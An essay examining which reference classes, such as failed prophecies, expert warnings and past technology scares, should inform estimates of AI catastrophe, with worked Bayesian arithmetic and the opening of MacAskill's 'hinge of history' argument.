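# Which past cases should claims of AI catastrophe be judged by?

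## What a reference class is and how it changes the estimate

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups a new case with to estimate how likely it is to turn out a given way. The share of those past cases that turned out that way is the base rate. Insurers use base rates to price policies, and doctors use them to quote risks. The same reasoning is common in arguments about whether artificial intelligence could end or transform human history. Sceptics argue that people have predicted the end of the world many times and were wrong every time, so the people now warning about AI are probably wrong too. The usual reply is that the sceptics have counted the wrong cases.

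Suppose a researcher who builds AI systems says that within twenty years such systems may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Her statement can be classed as a prediction of the end of the world, a forecast about a technology, a specialist's warning about a hazard in her own field, or, in part, an extrapolation from measured growth in what AI systems can do. The counts below are invented round numbers that illustrate how much the estimate can differ between classes.

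| The warning counted as | Supposed record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A prophecy of the end | 0 of 100 came true | about 0.5% |
| A technology forecast | 30 of 100 came true | about 30% |
| An expert's warning of a hazard | 10 of 100 came true | about 10% |
| A trend that continues | 80 of 100 held | about 80% |

The estimate from a hundred failures is small but not zero, because a hundred cases cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand. The researcher, her reasons and the technology are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is 160 times the lowest.

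Taking the outside view means estimating from the outcomes of similar past cases, while taking the inside view means estimating from the details and causes of the case at hand. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that people now also use the terms for other contrasts, such as whether someone has taken other people's opinions into account, and that some writers would drop the terms altogether. The experimental support is for the outside view in the narrow sense of counting past cases.

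### The planning experiments

That support comes from research on how long projects take. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. It illustrates this with a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with in Israel in 1976, which was developing a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. According to the paper, about a year into the project each member wrote down how many months the team needed to finish a complete draft. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average.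 The team carried on, and the work took about eight more years.

The story is a good one, but it is weak evidence. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's figures in this case "surely a fluke". He argues instead on general grounds that a properly chosen reference class gives the forecaster a roughly correct estimate. That argument depends heavily on how the class is chosen.

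Better evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and 29.7% finished within the time they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the inside view put them in roughly the right order, but its forecasts were too short on average.

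When Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task ahead and 7% were about the past. In a further experiment, reminding students of the past did little by itself. The 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial of about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. In the control group, 29% finished by the time they had predicted. Among students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, 38% did, a difference small enough to be chance. A third group also had to describe how they could end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. Only this group avoided the optimistic bias, and 60% of them finished by their predicted time.

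Advocates of the outside view mention the rest of that result less often. The third group's predictions missed by 1.9 days on average and the control group's by 1.8. Thinking about the past made the errors fall on both sides of the truth but did not make them smaller. A prediction based only on the students' history would have been much too pessimistic, because they reported that they typically finished about one day before a deadline, and they finished this task several days before. In the last of the five studies, outside observers, who relied more on a student's past record, overestimated how long the student would take.

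Other experiments gave more support to relying on the past record alone. People who had described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before its deadline but finished it one day before, which was also when they said they had finished earlier ones.

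*From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged its members to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods. The research on planning establishes that people who reason only from their plans tend to underestimate how long the work will take. But it comes from settings with many past cases that had much the same causes, and where the outcome arrived within weeks or years. A warning about AI has none of these advantages, and the first difficulty is deciding which cases to count.

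### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose, he wrote, that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, and both apply to an Englishman with tuberculosis, but the first is a reason for him to stay away and the second is a reason to go.

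One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for picking the right one. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named this the reference class problem in 1949. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, that means looking for statistics on Englishmen with tuberculosis, preferably of his age. A commenter in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a 2009 discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave much the same advice for contested predictions, suggesting that people intersect the proposed classes to get a smaller and more relevant one.

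The advice is sensible where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, its two halves conflict, because each added condition removes cases. Predictions of the end of the world number at least in the hundreds. But if we count only those that specialists made about a technology they were building, and only where that technology was meant to do intellectual work better than people, very little remains besides the present warning about AI. The narrow class has too few cases for statistics, and the wide one is of doubtful relevance, so in practice people stop narrowing wherever they choose. This leaves room for what critics call reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion.

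In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem remains even if probabilities are not frequencies. The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, so someone has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a statement, which depends on which evidence one takes and how one describes it. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a kind of physical set-up to produce a result, and any actual set-up is of many kinds. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they ask only that beliefs be consistent with each other, they avoid the problem but offer no guidance on what to believe. If they add a rule tying belief to observed frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use. Hájek concludes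 that a probability is always relative to some description of the case. John Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50, and another given only that he is English. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but Hájek concedes that it does not settle which of them Smith should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) sides with Hájek, arguing that calling probabilities degrees of belief leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain them.

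*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) maintains that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability comes from a method that selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. A method is calibrated on a set of cases if its predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so people should use one that is calibrated on the set they care about. An insurer with ten thousand policies can work this way without asking what any one policyholder's true risk is. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a compatible result for statistics and machine learning, finding that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem but leaves the individual case unsolved.

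Human extinction is an extreme example of an individual case. Höltgen concedes that we can't expect a method to be calibrated on a few decisions with very high stakes, but thinks that its good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust it, and that more caution than usual may be sensible. So the pragmatic reply is convincing for insurance and weather, but mostly stops working for AI catastrophe.

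### Claims, events and three propositions

Some of the disagreement comes from treating classes of claims and classes of events as interchangeable. A class of claims, such as failed prophecies, consists of past predictions and is scored by how often they came true. A class of events consists of past occurrences, such as species extinctions or the arrivals of new general-purpose technologies, and is scored by how often they led to a given outcome.

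A class of claims and a class of events can have very different base rates, even when they concern the same subject. Nobody has reliably predicted the date and place of a major earthquake, and people who announce one are nearly always wrong. Yet earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more strike somewhere in the world around fifteen times a year. The failed announcements are a reason to ignore the next announcement, but not to build weaker houses. Similarly, a long list of failed predictions of catastrophe is good evidence about how much to trust people who make them, but rather poor evidence about how often civilisations run into serious trouble. A class of claims is most useful to someone who knows only that a claim has been made and cannot examine the reasons for it.

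It also matters what, exactly, the class is supposed to be evidence about. Three propositions tend to travel together in this debate:

1. Capability: AI will soon be very capable.
2. Transformation: AI will transform human history.
3. Catastrophe: AI will kill or disempower humanity.

Each claim requires more to be true than the one before, and a reference class may be evidence about one but not the others. The 80% in the table above concerns capability, since a steady rise in test scores is evidence that scores will keep rising, but not about what very capable systems would do to people. Forecasts of when a machine would first perform some task also concern capability, mainly its timing. If researchers in the 1960s expected human-level machines far too early, that is a reason to distrust today's dates, but it doesn't show whether such machines would be dangerous once built. Prophecies of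 a new age or a final judgment are relevant to transformation and catastrophe, but hardly any of them made a checkable statement about what a device could do.

Sceptics conclude from failed prophecies that AI's abilities are hype, and some of the worried conclude from a rising capability curve that humanity is in danger. Both skip intermediate steps that need their own estimates. Someone who assigns a probability of 90% to capability, 50% to transformation given capability, and 10% to catastrophe given transformation gets 4.5% for catastrophe. A reference class that raised the capability estimate to 100% would raise the result only to 5%.

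Once the propositions are separated, the four numbers in the table are not all estimates of the same probability. The 0.5% from prophecies and the 10% from expert warnings still conflict, because both concern catastrophe.

### Priors and updating

A base rate is where an estimate starts. In Kahneman's example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City guesses that her height is the average for women there. After learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, they guess higher.

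In probability theory the starting figure is the prior, the probability given to a claim before its specific evidence is weighed. The strength of the evidence is the Bayes factor: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two combine by multiplication, once the prior is in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

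Suppose two people agree that the existing evidence on AI risk had a 60% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 3% chance if it is not, which is a Bayes factor of 20. One uses the prophecies as the reference class and starts at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 199, or about 9%. The other uses expert warnings and starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or about 69%. Their different reference classes lead one to think catastrophe unlikely and the other to think it likely, even though they agree about the evidence.

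A second, independent body of evidence of the same strength would take the two estimates to about 67% and 98%. The reference class therefore matters less when the specific evidence is stronger. Almost any starting point will do if that evidence is overwhelming, but the choice of class can determine the final estimate if the evidence consists of arguments that informed people assess very differently.

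However, no piece of evidence should count twice. Someone who chooses expert warnings as the reference class because the researcher is an expert has already used that expertise and cannot count it again as a reason to update. The same method can take account of a record of failed claims. If people would announce the end about as often whether or not it was coming, the announcement has a Bayes factor close to 1 and should barely change the estimate.

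The remaining piece of arithmetic concerns classes in which nothing has ever come true. Dividing successes by cases gives zero, and a prior of zero is useless, because no Bayes factor, however large, can raise it. The standard remedy is to begin with a spread of belief over all the rates that might be the true one. A common choice is the distribution that statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which is symmetrical between success and failure and puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 1. Each observed success adds one to its first number and each failure adds one to its second. The estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. After n failures and no success it is

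0.5 / (n + 1)

Ten failures give an estimate of 4.5%, a hundred give 0.5% (the figure in the table) and a thousand give 0.05%. Laplace instead started by assuming that all rates are equally likely, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures, or about 1% after a hundred. So these two standard formulas differ by a factor of two at most.

The choice of what to count can change the estimate by much more. The formula treats every failure as a separate, independent trial, but past predictions rarely fit that description. If fifty sects each set one date for the end of the world and all were wrong, the estimate is about 1%. If each sect then recalculated and set four more dates, and every failed date counts, the estimate falls to 0.2%, although the number of sects, and arguably the number of mistakes, is the same.

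## Failed prophecies as the reference class

The bluntest case for counting AI warnings among failed prophecies came from taw, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor. In 2010 taw put the singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will soon radically change the world, in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world". Taw argued that this class is huge and that none of the beliefs in it has come true. Taw invited readers who disagreed to find a convincing class in which such things are common, or to explain why the outside view fails for this kind of question, but accepted that the singularity was very improbable.

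A few weeks earlier, in November 2009, taw had reached a similar conclusion without citing any religion. In the opening post of *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw used the class of "science-y Doomsday predictors", giving as examples the zoologist Paul Ehrlich on overpopulation and Matt Simmons on peak oil, when world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. Some peak oil forecasters, taw recalled, had expected the economy to collapse and more than half of humanity to die. According to taw, no scientific prediction of doom had ever come true, and the optimists were virtually always right.

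### The secular record

Ehrlich deserves his place in most versions of this argument. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and in 1970 he put the toll at 100 to 200 million people a year for the next ten years. Nothing close to that happened. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), a hostile editorial, puts Ehrlich's figure beside a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

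The editorial's other main example is President Carter, who said in 1977 that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Proven reserves in the United States alone have since grown by 28%. This example is weaker because Carter said "could", and because proven reserves are only the oil that companies have already found and can extract at a profit, so the total grows as they explore. One commenter complained more broadly that taw's list confused science with the press, and asked when the scientific literature had ever agreed that catastrophic overpopulation was certain or that oil production was about to decline.

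In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model, World3, to argue that industry would run out of raw materials and poison its surroundings. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor points out that food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than then. The forecast about raw materials clearly failed. The pollution forecast is harder to judge, because most wealthy countries forced industry to filter and treat its waste during the 1970s, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

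*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) starts the list earlier, between the world wars, when Stanley Baldwin, at various times Britain's prime minister, said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later announced that the end of all life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that he believed nothing could prevent. In Mueller's account, alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and took up AI when those threats subsided.

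In *The Doom Franchise*, written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) calls the people who warn about AI a "millenarian death cult". He argues that their use of computation is new. Ehrlich's rough sums gave way to the charts of the World3 computer model, and Recht sees the same false objectivity in those charts and in *AI 2027*, a popular scenario of how AI might develop.

Prominent, educated people with data have repeatedly forecast collapse within a few decades, and the collapse did not come. That record supports betting against another such forecast when all we know about it is that a similar person made it.

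### What a shared form shows

A second strand of the argument comes from the study of religion. Geraci (2008) argues in *Apocalyptic AI* that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic movements had three main elements: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live in it. He finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. The new world is cyberspace, which people will enter by copying their minds into machines. Evolution replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen. Both men also expect powerful computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them so precisely that the copy is as good as the original.

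The parallels are close, but they concern people who looked forward to the singularity, so they bear much more on the belief that AI will transform history than on the belief that it will kill us. Geraci (2010) also does not draw the sceptic's conclusion, and says in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that these ideas matter for public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to catastrophe. His template for end-of-the-world stories has six stages: a corrupted present, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and a utopia. He fits AI to each stage, with mass unemployment as the suffering and the researcher who makes AI safe as the rescuer. He infers from this resemblance that warnings of AI catastrophe should matter less to policy and are more interesting as an expression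 of ancient anxieties.

That inference is too quick. Thelot fills all six stages by combining the hopes of people building AI with the fears of people who want them to stop, so neither group believes the full story. The template also fits true warnings. His own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their announcement would include a prophecy, a threat to survival and a hoped-for rescue, and still be correct.

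The comparison with failed prophecies works better as an argument about what causes belief in AI catastrophe. If people are disposed to expect the end of the world, and attach that expectation to whatever seems powerful at the time, then a movement predicting doom from AI would probably have appeared whether or not AI was dangerous. Suppose the chance of such a movement was 80% if AI is harmless and 95% if it is dangerous. Its existence is then weak evidence of danger, with a Bayes factor of about 1.2, which would raise someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 1.2%. The psychological explanation therefore removes a reason for alarm, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.1% unless the 1% already rested on trust in the people raising the alarm.

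There is plenty of anecdotal evidence for the disposition itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025), a satire by the blogger Scott Alexander, opens with a list of people Christians have identified as the Antichrist. A renegade bishop chose Pope John XV in the tenth century, Russian Old Believers chose Napoleon in the nineteenth, and American evangelicals have since proposed Saddam Hussein and Barack Obama. Alexander attributes these mistakes to chronocentrism, the tendency to think one's own era uniquely important. The philosopher William MacAskill has stated that suspicion more formally.

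Geraci comes closer to a comparison by looking at Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred and people received robots without an apocalyptic story. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced the machines. This suggests that local religion shapes what people expect from a technology. But Japan is one country, the machines were factory robots and not superintelligent systems, and Geraci himself says the subject needs considerably more data.

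### Which past fears belong in the class

Many people who dismiss AI risk believe that every important technology once aroused the same fear. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) says that dire predictions accompany every "so-called dangerous advance". Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a New York Times DealBook panel that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world.

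Nobody in the early scares over trains and electricity seems to have argued that either would end the human race. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain, and that many passengers carried a hidden madness that could break out during a journey. Newspapers spread the alarm, and by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. The science was wrong, but the feared harm was to passengers and whoever sat near them. New Yorkers came to fear electricity after several fatal accidents with overhead wires, including that of the lineman John Feeks, whose body hung smouldering in the wires for most of an hour. They demanded that the companies bury the cables. Thomas Edison, who was selling the rival system, campaigned against alternating current by arranging public electrocutions of animals.

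The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better match because it also raised fears that a new machine would cause extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, alleging that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who had studied the question rejected that fear. By contrast, *Memetic Judo #1*, an online reply to the "doomsday prophets" argument, points out that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried about AI.

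Landau-Taylor argues against AI doom but reaches the same conclusion about the nineteenth century. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or even from the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light were changing daily life in the cities. The nearest thing was the "coal question", the worry that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, which intellectuals discussed but the public barely noticed.

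The first such fear to win a mass following came after the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West began to say that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. By his account, the fears became more specific after 1945. People first feared the explosive force of nuclear bombs, then lasting fallout from "cobalt bombs", and in the 1980s nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. The industrial fears were overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. That makes eight popular fears before AI. He doesn't count medieval millenarians as predecessors, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, although he thinks the psychological effects on believers were much the same.

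Landau-Taylor also describes a common life cycle for these predictions. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. In his view the error always lies in the step from "possible in principle" to "soon", and he thinks AI warnings repeat it. This fairly describes how the public came to believe in several of these dangers. But whether the step from possible to soon is justified still has to be checked in each case, and Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits.

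Taw's own class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, has a different membership problem. Readers objected that new worlds have arrived, with agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. They are right about the events, but Taw was counting beliefs, and hardly anyone in 1770 held a belief about industrialisation that could have come true. Landau-Taylor says that only a few intellectuals grasped how much technology would matter. Benjamin Franklin, for one, saw from the first hot air balloons that air power would change war. Predictions of transformation therefore have a very poor record, even though a few transformations have happened, mostly without being accurately predicted. Someone who uses that record to argue that history will have no more great breaks has switched from a class of claims to a class of events.

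Even Recht gives a further reason to doubt that AI warnings belong with the sects. He complains that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars want to build. A sect that calculated the date of the Last Judgment had no way to bring it about. If Recht is right about the companies, their plans should therefore count as evidence in a way that a prophet's conviction never did.

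Taw conceded in 2009 that a determined person could find a reference class to support any conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, replied that they should stop comparing cases and look at causes.

### Counting the failures

Even if failed prophecies are the right class, the formula for a record with no successes, 0.5 / (n + 1), requires the number of failures, n. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list, with more than 200 entries, of dates on which someone publicly expected the world to end. With 200 failures, the formula gives 0.25%. But most of the entries come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many prophets in one tradition worked from the same texts, so the estimate depends on what counts as a separate failure.

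| What counts as one failure | Number | Estimate for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Each date on the list | 200 | 0.25% |
| Each technological fear in Palladium's history | 8 | 5.6% |
| Each religion behind most of the dates | 3 | 12.5% |

The largest of these estimates is fifty times the smallest. The last row is extreme, since it treats two thousand years of separate mistakes as three, but the first is extreme too. Statisticians have a rough correction for surveys in which people in the same group tend to give similar answers. If any two cases have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

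n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 200 dates are worth fewer than ten, and the estimate rises from 0.25% to nearly 5%. Nobody has measured the correlation between prophecies, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The eight technological fears have the same problem on a smaller scale. Three are about nuclear war, and counting those as one leaves six fears and an estimate of 7%. Nuclear weapons and global warming are also still with us, so the fears about them count as failures only if the time for them to come true has passed. Dropping both leaves four fears and an estimate of 10%. Some of the original eight were also promoted by the same people. Ehrlich popularised the fear of overpopulation and later became a chief organiser of the nuclear winter campaign.

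The success rate also has to be low because the world can end only once, so at most one of 200 dates could ever have been right. In the 2009 discussion, DanArmak argued that if people predict many disasters and no more than one happens, any particular scenario must be improbable. SilasBarta replied that what matters is the risk of any such disaster, whatever its cause. Both points are correct. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1% chance each are all unlikely, but together they make a 10% risk. The record of individual prophecies is relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution against a single danger, which was DanArmak's concern, but it is much weaker evidence about the total risk.

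Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years have made themselves impossible to refute, because if nothing happens they can claim to have been 90% right. He has a point, since ten uneventful years would favour a sceptic who put the chance at 0.1% by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9). But for the same reason, a 10% warning that passes without incident should not be listed as a failed prophecy, as Morgenthau's claim that nothing could prevent nuclear war should be. A long enough series of 10% warnings does become testable. Ten independent ones would all pass without incident about 35% of the time, but a hundred would do so only about 0.003% of the time.

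Finally, the formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one case to the next. That is reasonable for prophecies based on scripture but doubtful for technology. Landau-Taylor admits that the power to destroy grows over time and that we are surely closer to a technological apocalypse now than in 1918. *Memetic Judo #1* borrows the phrase "blast radius" for this. An accident in an explosives factory can destroy a city block and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities, so the largest possible accident has been growing. We can't tell from this growth when, or whether, an accident could kill everyone, but it does mean that failed predictions from 1930 should count for less than those from last year.

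### Records that nobody could keep

A different objection is that the count of zero may be uninformative because of an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Suppose we count only prophecies of human extinction, and that each had the same unknown chance of coming true.

1. If any of them had come true, nobody would now be alive to add it to the list.
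2. So everyone who ever consults such a list will find no successes on it.
3. They will find none whether the chance was very small or fairly large.
4. A result that is certain on either hypothesis cannot favour one over the other.

Two hundred independent prophecies would all fail about 13% of the time if each had a 1% chance of coming true, and about 98% of the time if each had a 0.01% chance. Normally, 200 failures would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of about seven. But given that someone is alive to count them, the probability of finding 200 failures is 100% in both cases, so the failures favour neither figure.

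Philosophers dispute the last step. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, yet he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If survival can be evidence in his case, perhaps it can in ours. Even if the objection succeeds completely, it only cancels the evidence from the fact that none of the prophecies came true. It doesn't raise anyone's estimate above what it was before they saw the list, and there are other good reasons to distrust dates calculated from the Book of Revelation.

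When SilasBarta raised the objection in 2009, taw replied, persuasively, that most predicted disasters would have left plenty of witnesses. Taw's examples included nuclear war, food shortages, oil shortages, flu and AIDS pandemics, mass terrorism and a series of takeovers by barbarians, Catholics and communists. In taw's view, almost none of these had brought the predicted suffering and collapse, and no selection effect can explain why. Taw added that the effect matters only for disasters that kill either everybody or nobody. If nuclear war had a real chance of destroying humanity, taw argued, we should have seen smaller nuclear wars every couple of years, with millions of deaths.

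SilasBarta answered that smaller disasters have happened. Civilisations have fallen, or at least lost technology, with Rome and the end of the Islamic Golden Age among the examples. In the long argument about Rome that followed, Taw said that its centre had merely shifted east, where the empire did well until 1071. DanArmak replied that the empire lost almost all of its western half in the century after 376, and that the people there, mostly farmers, could not simply have moved. Scott Alexander later made a similar point, giving the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples of predicted mass deaths that did happen.

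AIDS is therefore on taw's list of failed predictions and on Alexander's list of fulfilled ones. Both entries are defensible, because the disease has killed tens of millions of people but civilisation did not collapse. Baldwin's speech about the next war can also be counted either way. Mueller counts it as a failure, and European civilisation did survive. But Baldwin correctly predicted that another great war was coming and that aircraft would devastate cities. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

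*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) compares AI doom to an older prophecy, a sermon that Archbishop Wulfstan of York gave in 1014. Wulfstan told the English that the world was nearing its end, and Robbins notes that it wasn't. But a Viking army had already burned Oxford, and the king had fled to Normandy, so Wulfstan's listeners would have been right to prepare for something terrible, though not for the Last Judgment.

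So taw's reply works against anyone who wants to explain away the whole record as a selection effect, but only by replacing prophecies of extinction with predictions of great disaster, some of which have come true. A sceptic who counts only prophecies of extinction can still say that all of them failed, but selection may explain that. The argument from missing small disasters also depends on the hazard. It is strong for wars and epidemics, which come in every size. For AI, it works only if a system able to kill everyone would probably follow others that killed thousands, which is plausible but far from certain.

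### The argument from coffee

Much of the popular debate relies on a single example rather than a list. In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about a thread whose argument he summarised roughly as follows: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He said he had often met the same argument with other examples, usually overpopulation or global cooling, and he tried several ways of making sense of it.

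The argument from failed prophecies may mean that most technologies turn out well, but people also apply it to overpopulation, which is not a technology. It may mean that the world has never ended, but people who feared overpopulation or global cooling mostly predicted many deaths rather than human extinction, and nobody thought that coffee would end the world. Or it may mean that fears can be mistaken, which refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few people are.

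In the reading Alexander takes most seriously, the coffee example is meant to remind listeners of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, until they conclude that people often worry about nothing. Alexander replies that it is just as easy to list dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use the reminder properly, one would have to show that needless fears are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks nobody has done this and suspects it may be impossible.

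Alexander also argues that the weight of an example depends on how it was chosen. If someone drew a past fear at random and it turned out to be groundless, that would be slight evidence that fears in general are groundless. If someone went looking for a groundless fear, finding one shows only that at least one exists, which everybody knew. He acknowledges that his own side uses examples with the same logical form as the coffee story. For instance, the AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

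Alexander's test needs one correction because it mixes two comparisons. Comparing needless fears with ignored dangers shows whether people worry too much or too little overall. How far to trust a warning depends instead on how many fears were justified and how many were needless. In a hypothetical society with 90 needless fears, 10 justified ones, and 100 dangers that nobody mentioned until it was too late, only one warning in ten is right. A sceptic there can fairly discount the next warning but shouldn't conclude that all is well, because the society overlooks most of what harms it. Real cases are harder to count because people did warn about many of the ignored dangers. Those warnings belong among the justified ones, and they seldom appear on lists of failed predictions.

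The coffee example isn't a clear case of a failed prophecy. According to a footnote in Alexander's post, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would foster revolution. Organising in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution, so monarchs had reason to worry.

Neither side has a proper sample. In the 2009 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting a history of disputed topics, coding each for features such as who was mainstream and who was contrarian, and testing statistically which rules of thumb had picked the winner. On the EA Forum, marcel2 found no sign of a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe to society, and called for one. One column would record whether several of the people working on the technology had thought it dangerous. Without that column, Ehrlich, the man in Hawaii and the AI researchers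 would all be counted as the same kind of case.

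## All people who will ever live as the reference class

William MacAskill argues for scepticism without relying on a list of past predictions. His argument applies to any claim of epochal significance, meaning a claim that the present or near future is a decisive period in all of human history. His reference class is everyone who has ever lived or ever will. Very few of them can be among the most influential, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were.

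The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two views that might support this claim. On the "time of perils" view, people have recently gained the power to destroy themselves, and the danger will fade if they survive the next few centuries. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whoever controls the first superintelligent AI will permanently determine the future of civilisation, and if nobody controls it, the AI's own goals will determine that future.

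MacAskill defines a time as influential to the extent that a person living then can do a lot of expected good by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He chose this definition to help answer whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a 5% real return, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending today makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good. The definition also makes influence depend on knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole course of history but had no way of knowing it, he lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

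He tests the hypothesis that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million.

### The self-sampling assumption

MacAskill gets a prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone in your reference class. If m of the n people in that class have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so if you live there, the probability that you are one of its hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million before you consider any evidence about how funny you are.

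For influence, n depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, which at a billion people per century would mean ten thousand trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be a trillion trillion.

| People still to come | Prior of being among the million most influential |
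|---|---|
| A hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Ten thousand trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion |

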